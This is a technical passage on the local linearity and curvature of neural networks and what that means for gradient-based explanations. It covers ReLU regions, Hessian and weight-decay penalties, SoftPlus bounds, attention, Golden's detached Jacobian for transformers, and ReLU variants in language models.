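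The Hessian penalty helped most for a given accuracy. It raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 with almost no loss of accuracy, and only stronger penalties reduced accuracy substantially. Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability, and nearly doubled the correlation of a ReLU network before accuracy began to fall.

A network with all three changes also had more stable integrated gradients, whose correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82. But these tests used random noise, so they don't show how well the trained networks would resist a deliberate attack like the one from 2019.

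Lowering $\beta$ helps only if training doesn't undo it. A SoftPlus network with $\beta = 1$ computes the same function as one with $\beta = 10$ and suitably rescaled weights and biases, so $\beta$ alone doesn't limit the curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the weights of their trained networks were about the same size at different values of $\beta$, so training had not cancelled the smoothing.

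They also derived a bound for ReLU networks. If the output is constant along a path, the squared change in the gradient is at most the number of kinks in the path times $P^2$, where $P$ is the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. They conclude that weight decay makes explanations more robust. But the bound is weak, because no gradient can be longer than $P$, so the squared change can't exceed $4P^2$ even on a path with thousands of kinks. Smaller weights also shorten the gradient, which reduces the bound without making the map's pattern more stable. The correlations in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on the gradient's size.

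### Why a Hessian penalty has no effect on a ReLU network

All the networks with a Hessian penalty used SoftPlus. To estimate the penalty without computing the whole Hessian, Dombrowski and colleagues draw a random vector $v$, compute the slope $v \cdot \nabla f$ along it, and differentiate this slope with respect to the input. The squared length of the result equals the penalty on average.

In a ReLU network, $v \cdot \nabla f$ is constant within each linear region, so its derivative there is zero for every $v$. The penalty is therefore zero at every training image that isn't on a boundary, whatever the weights are, so it has no effect on training. A network whose input gradient reversed at every boundary would have the same penalty as one whose input gradient never changed. The penalties that enlarge regions avoid this problem because they use pre-activations and first derivatives, which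 depend on the weights.

### Is an unstable gradient wrong?

One reply to the instability objection is that the gradient is correct and the network itself is unstable. In the example, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.6 at (1.5, 2) and by 0.9 at (2, 1). An explanation that gave the same slopes at both inputs would be wrong about at least one of them. Likewise, the gradient map of a manipulated photograph gives the true slope of the logit at that image. On this view, we should fix the network rather than smooth the map.

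The reply is right about sensitivity to very small changes. However, most readers of a gradient map want to know about larger changes, and two very different gradients at nearby inputs can't both be reliable for those. Suppose we use each gradient to predict the output at (4, 2). From (2, 1), the prediction is 10 + 18 + 3 = 31, which is the true output. From (1.5, 2), it is 10 + 15 = 25, which is too low by 6, even though the gradient is exact at (1.5, 2). In general, if two predictions of the same output differ, at least one is wrong by at least half the difference.

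Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this kind of change between images and slightly altered copies that the network misclassified. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients of all the regions on the way to the altered copy. The average relative difference was more than 250%. The original gradient was enough to find an alteration that changed the class, but it poorly described the slope along the way.

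The reply also doesn't show that sensitivity measures contribution. The manipulated integrated gradients may be correct averages along their paths, but someone who reads them as the reasons for a prediction would give different reasons for two images that look the same and have the same output. The reply doesn't apply in this form to methods that alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, because their maps are neither the true slope nor an average of true slopes.

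A gradient can also be right about the network but wrong about the data. Dethise and Canini trained a network on a function of five inputs. In each quarter of the input space, the function depends on only some of those inputs. In several regions, the network gave an irrelevant input a larger slope than a relevant one. This was a real flaw in the network, and smoothing the slopes could have hidden it.

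### Separating the signal from local noise

In *Tapping Into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) argues that the raw gradient is not the best account of a ReLU network because it mixes a stable pattern that the network has learned with noise from individual regions. His method leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the ones and zeros in the backward pass with numbers between 0 and 1 that increase with each neuron's pre-activation. This reduces the contribution of neurons that are barely on and includes some contribution from neurons that are almost on.

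He applied this to three networks pretrained on ImageNet and reported detailed maps of features that people can recognise. He hypothesises that it works because, early in training, the network settles on a stable set of strongly active paths, which can be identified from the sizes of the pre-activations. The recognisable maps are consistent with this hypothesis, but they don't establish that the network relies on those features.

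If we apply such a method to the example network, using the S-shaped function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ in place of the ones and zeros, the slopes become (7.1, 3.1) at (2, 1) and (6.4, 4.2) at (1.5, 2). These are much closer to each other than the true gradients, (9, 3) and (6, 6), but neither is the network's slope at that input. Using them to predict the output at (4, 2) gives 27.4 and 25.9, which nearly agree but are both below the true output of 31.

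## Does exact local linearity hold for networks with smooth activations or attention?

Exact local linearity generally does not hold for networks with smooth activations or attention. The first-order expansion is exact inside a region only if every layer is affine once the activation pattern is fixed. Composing piecewise-affine components gives another piecewise-affine function, but a single curved component usually makes the expansion inexact. The table covers the common components.

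| Component | Piecewise affine? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Yes | It is a weighted sum with shared weights. |
| Average pooling | Yes | It is a weighted sum with equal weights. |
| Residual connection | Yes | It adds a block's input to the block's output, and a sum of piecewise-affine functions is piecewise affine. |
| Batch normalisation after training | Yes | It shifts and rescales by stored constants. |
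| Max pooling | Yes, with extra boundaries | It passes on one of its inputs, and the choice changes where two of them tie. |
| Layer and RMS normalisation | No | They divide by a number computed from the current input. |
| GELU and Swish | No | Their slopes change continuously. |
| SwiGLU | No | It multiplies two functions of the input, one of them curved. |
| Softmax attention | No | It averages vectors with weights that themselves depend on the input. |

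Batch normalisation is piecewise affine only after training. During training, it divides by the standard deviation of the current minibatch, which depends on the inputs. Afterwards, it uses stored averages instead. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas et al., 2022) describes the rescaling as multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix.

With max pooling, a region's description must also specify which input is largest in each pool. If the first of four numbers is the largest, three inequalities between affine functions hold, so the region is still convex. Everything derived so far therefore applies to a convolutional classifier with ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation, but not to a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because every transformer block has attention and normalisation.

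### A crease becomes a narrow band

Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus turns each crease into a narrow band of curvature. Ninety percent of the rise in slope from 0 to 1 happens between $z = -2.9/\beta$ and $z = 2.9/\beta$, so the band's width is inversely proportional to $\beta$.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived the exact input Hessian of a network with a smooth activation function $\sigma$. In the notation used for creases earlier, it is

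$$H = \sum_j c_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,\nabla z_j \nabla z_j^\top,$$

where $c_j$ is the downstream slope of neuron $j$. This is the ReLU formula with each delta replaced by a bump of finite height.

Suppose we replace the ReLUs in the example network with SoftPlus at $\beta = 10$. The strongest curvature is about 15 at (1.5, 1.5), which is on the old boundary of $a_1$, and about 0.003 at (2, 1), which is 0.71 away from that boundary. Raising $\beta$ to 100 increases the curvature at the first point to 150 and makes it negligible at the second.

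The curvature at (2, 1) is tiny but not zero. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that SoftPlus has no inactive side, because its second derivative is positive everywhere. The first-order expansion of a single SoftPlus neuron is therefore exact only at the point where we take it, however large $\beta$ is.

Curved terms can still cancel. For every $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x) - \mathrm{SoftPlus}(-x) = x.$$

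Automatic differentiation also gives the correct derivative here. Each SoftPlus has slope ½ at zero, so the two halves add up to 1, whereas the ReLU version of the same network gave 0.

Swish is $z/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and many papers call it SiLU when $\beta = 1$. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Both resemble ReLU but dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. GELU's second derivative is 0.80 at zero and turns negative beyond $\pm\sqrt{2}$, so GELU curves upwards near zero and slightly downwards further out.

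### A bound in place of exactness

For a smooth function, the textbook remainder integral gives a limit on the error of the first-order expansion. If the curvature along the step is never stronger than $M$, then

$$\big|f(x+d) - f(x) - \nabla f(x) \cdot d\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \|d\|^2.$$

For a single SoftPlus, $M = \beta/4$, so the linear approximation's error over a step of length $h$ is at most $\beta h^2/8$. The table compares this bound with the actual error at two points when we expand around $z = 1$.

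| Activation | Error at 0.5 | Bound at 0.5 | Error at −1 | Bound at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.0006 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 5 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 100$ | below $10^{-20}$ | 3.1 | 1.00 | 50 |
| ReLU | 0 | none | 1 | none |

As $\beta$ grows, the bound gets worse while the prediction at 0.5 gets better. The bound assumes the strongest curvature found anywhere, but the step from 1 to 0.5 never enters the band around zero. We can do better by using only the curvature along the step. If $|z|$ stays above some $m > 0$, the second derivative is at most $\beta e^{-\beta m}$, and the error is at most

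$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta e^{-\beta m} h^2.$$

For any step that does not touch the kink, this error goes to zero as $\beta$ grows, which recovers the exact expansion of ReLU. For a step that crosses the kink, the error approaches the ReLU error instead. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) accordingly lists the limit on how fast ReLU's slope can change as undefined.

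The curvature of a whole network also depends on its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Hessian of a fully connected network by a sum of products of the layers' weight sizes, multiplied by the largest second derivative of the activation function. For SoftPlus, this bound is proportional to $\beta$.

Singla and Feizi's formula gives tighter limits for networks with one hidden layer. In the exclusive-or network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus gives a curvature between $-\beta$ and $\beta/2$ at every input. With $\beta = 10$ and a step of length 0.1, the output is at most 0.05 below the linear prediction and at most 0.025 above it.

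Such limits can do some of the work that the region radius does in a ReLU network. Let $F$ be the difference between the predicted class's logit and another class's, $g$ the length of its gradient, and $-m$ the most negative curvature possible. A step of length $r$ leaves $F$ at no less than

$$F - g r - \tfrac{1}{2} m r^2,$$

so the other class cannot overtake while this is positive. If $F$, $g$ and $m$ are all 1, the prediction is safe up to a distance of 0.73, compared with 1 if the function were affine. Singla and Feizi solve a more precise version of this problem, which sometimes finds the nearest point on the decision boundary and proves that it is the nearest. On MNIST, this worked for 44% of cases in two-layer networks, 23% in three-layer networks and 20% in four-layer networks. They warn that ordinary training, especially of deep networks, can produce curvature bounds too large to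 be useful, so they also penalise the bound during training.

### Curvature relative to the gradient

A curvature of 1 matters more if the gradient has length 0.1 than if it has length 100. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient and call the result normalised curvature. They state that half its maximum limits the relative error of a linear prediction for a step of length 1, but this isn't quite right, because the gradient can grow along the step. The function $e^x$ has a normalised curvature of 1 everywhere, yet its expansion at 0 is wrong by 0.72 at $x = 1$, not by at most 0.5. If $\kappa$ is the largest normalised curvature, a correct bound is

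$$\frac{\big|f(x+d) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot d\big|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le \frac{e^{\kappa \|d\|} - 1 - \kappa\|d\|}{\kappa}.$$

For short steps this is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\|d\|^2$, so the idea behind their measure survives.

They also prove that a network's normalised curvature is at most the sum of its layers' normalised curvatures, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to and including it. Affine layers have no curvature, and a SoftPlus layer has normalised curvature of at most $\beta$. This suggests making $\beta$ trainable and penalising it, but when $\beta$ is small, the outputs of ordinary SoftPlus can grow large over many layers. Applying it $n$ times to 0 gives $\ln(n+1)/\beta$, which is about 30 for 20 layers with $\beta = 0.1$. They subtract $(\ln 2)/\beta$ so that 0 maps to 0. The corrected function approaches $x/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks and ReLU as it grows, so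 training can adjust each activation between nearly linear and nearly ReLU. In their experiments, these networks had lower curvature and more stable gradients than standard ones, with similar accuracy.

A large $\beta$ also requires more computation from methods that add up second derivatives along a path, because they have to sample the path finely enough to hit the narrow bands. For a single neuron, *Explaining Explanations* gives a bound on the number of samples needed, and this bound grows as $\beta^2$.

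### Why attention has no such bound

Srinivas and colleagues leave attention out of their analysis. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a vector called its embedding. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens from the product of their vectors, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and replaces each token's vector with a weighted average.

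Take two tokens whose vectors are single numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The scores for the first token are $x_1^2$ and $x_1 x_2$, so its new value is

$$p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_1(x_1 - x_2)}}.$$

With $x_1$ fixed and $u = x_1 - x_2$, the output is $x_1 - u$ plus a Swish function of $u$ with $\beta = x_1$. Its second derivative at $u = 0$ is $x_1/2$, so the curvature grows with the size of the input, and no single bound $M$ works for all inputs. A bound can still hold if we limit the range of the inputs.

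### Writing a language model as a matrix at one input

In a ReLU network without biases, such as Mohan's denoisers, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives back the output. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, obtained a similar identity for transformers by changing what counts as the Jacobian. His starting point is that each component of many open-weight language models has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. He runs the model on a text, holds every $A(x)$ at the value it took there, and differentiates only the remaining $x$. He holds three kinds of term constant:

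- In normalisation layers, he fixes the number that the layer divides by.
- In activation functions, he fixes the curved factor. For Swish this is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and for SwiGLU it is the whole gate, which leaves the other factor free to vary.
- In attention layers, he fixes the softmax weights, so each token's new vector is a fixed weighted average of the others.

He calls the result the detached Jacobian, after the PyTorch command that excludes a quantity from differentiation. It consists of one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and

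$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i,$$

where $y$ is the vector from which the model computes its scores for the next token. The identity needs linear layers without biases, which many open-weight models have.

Golden tested it on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B in size, and added examples from DeepSeek, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error was on the order of $10^{-14}$, about 50 times the rounding unit. The same multiple in 32-bit arithmetic would be an error of a few millionths. The product of the ordinary Jacobian and the input was not close to the output.

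For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token text took about 10 seconds. For longer texts, Golden computed only the strongest directions of each matrix, up to 16 for a text of 100 tokens.

These matrices had very low rank. Golden measured this by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix of rank 1 has a stable rank of 1. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, and the later tokens' matrices were also low-rank. The stable rank of the map from the input to each layer fell steadily with depth.

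He also translated the strongest directions into words. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions corresponded to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". The directions in early layers had no readable translation.

The tiny error confirms that the calculation is correct, but any correct calculation would produce it, because fixing the factors of a product doesn't change the product. Many other matrices would reproduce the output equally well. For a single input vector $x$ with output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top/\|x\|^2$ gives $y$ exactly and has a stable rank of exactly 1, whatever the model does. In SwiGLU, holding the other factor constant would also give a different matrix. Golden's matrices carry more information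 than $y x^\top/\|x\|^2$ because they are built from the model's weights, but neither the exact match nor a low rank alone shows that they explain the prediction.

Golden also supports his argument with a steering experiment. He computed the matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the outputs of the other two models he tried also mentioned the bridge. These three examples, which he presents as pilot results, suggest that the matrix contains something about the phrase. However, a matrix of nearly rank one sends almost every input in the same direction, so part of the effect could be the same as adding a fixed vector, the usual way to steer a model.

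### Why this matrix is not a derivative

If $f(x) = A(x)\,x$, a change in $x$ affects the output both directly and through $A(x)$. The true derivative includes both effects, but the detached Jacobian treats $A(x)$ as constant and so omits the second. For ReLU, $A(x)$ is the on/off state, which is constant inside a region, so the detached Jacobian equals the true derivative there. For the components of a transformer, $A(x)$ changes continuously with $x$, so the two differ.

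The table uses each of the two matrices to predict the output after the input changes. Each prediction is the original output plus the matrix times the change in input. The attention example is the two-token layer above.

| Component | Change of input | Output before | Output after | Derivative predicts | Detached Jacobian predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, $\beta = 1$ | 1 → 1.1 | 0.731 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
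| RMS normalisation | (3, 4) → (3.3, 4.4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.93, 1.24) |
| Attention | (1, 0) → (1, −1) | 0.731 | 0.762 | 0.659 | 0.462 |

RMS normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so making the vector 10% longer doesn't change the output. The detached Jacobian holds the divisor fixed, so it predicts an output 10% larger. In the attention example, the detached Jacobian gets the direction of the change wrong because it holds the attention weights fixed. Lowering $x_2$ reduces the weight on the second token, which raises the output by more than the lower value reduces it.

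The derivative predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input, but multiplying it by the original input does not reproduce the output. The product is 0.93 for Swish, (0, 0) for RMS normalisation and 1.12 for attention. In a bias-free ReLU network, one matrix does both, whereas in a transformer we need a different matrix for each purpose.

Golden describes the mapping as "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear. It is accurate only at the input where he computed it, and he expects the matrices to be extremely different a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, not points between them. This is a fair answer to questions about tiny changes to an embedding, but it doesn't show what would happen if one word were different, since the new word changes the attention weights and divisors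 that he held fixed to compute the matrix.

### Language models with ReLU layers

Besides attention, each block of a typical transformer has a feed-forward layer, a network with one hidden layer that processes each token's vector separately. Some language models use ReLU as the activation function in this network. *R-Sparse* (2025) gives OPT as an example and says that most modern models use SiLU or GELU instead.

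Smooth activations seem to have only a modest advantage over ReLU. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the benefits of SiLU as minor but consistent, and uses ReLU in its own models because the resulting zeros save computation. But according to *R-Sparse*, swapping ReLU into an existing model damages it, and recovering its performance takes extensive further training. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) cites evidence that the switch is possible with minimal loss, and lists newer variants such as squared ReLU and dReLU, which applies ReLU to both factors of a gated layer.

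Not all of these variants make the feed-forward layer piecewise affine. Let $h$ be the layer's input vector after normalisation. The table gives the output of one hidden neuron, leaving out biases.

| Type of layer | Hidden neuron | Inside a region of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h)$ | Affine |
| Squared ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h)^2$ | Quadratic |
| Gated ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h)\,(v \cdot h)$ | Quadratic |
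| dReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot h)$ | Quadratic |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{Swish}(w \cdot h)\,(v \cdot h)$ | Curved, with no regions |

In the quadratic cases, a single layer's regions are still convex, but an exact expansion within a region needs the second-order term. For example, if a squared-ReLU neuron's pre-activation rises from 2 to 3, its output rises from 4 to 9. The first-order expansion gives 8, and the second-order term adds the remaining 1.

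*BitSparse* (2026) measured the share of neurons that are off in two models with squared ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, it rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention with other kinds of layer, it averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. Inside a region, the quadratic function computed by a squared-ReLU layer in Nemotron-H-8B therefore involves only about 7% of the layer's hidden neurons. The size of the regions can't be inferred from these shares, because a neuron can be off by a wide or narrow margin.

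Even with ordinary ReLU, only the feed-forward layer is piecewise affine, and only as a function of $h$. If we change $h$ without switching any neuron in that layer on or off, the gradient predicts the layer's output exactly. If we instead change the vector before normalisation, or a token's embedding, the prediction is no longer exact, because the change also passes through a normalisation layer and usually through attention. In a typical transformer, even the last feed-forward layer's output goes through one more normalisation before the model computes its logits. The logits of a ReLU transformer are therefore not piecewise affine in its input embeddings. They would be if we held every attention weight and every normalisation divisor constant, but this would give us Golden's kind of matrix, which ignores how those quantities depend on the input.
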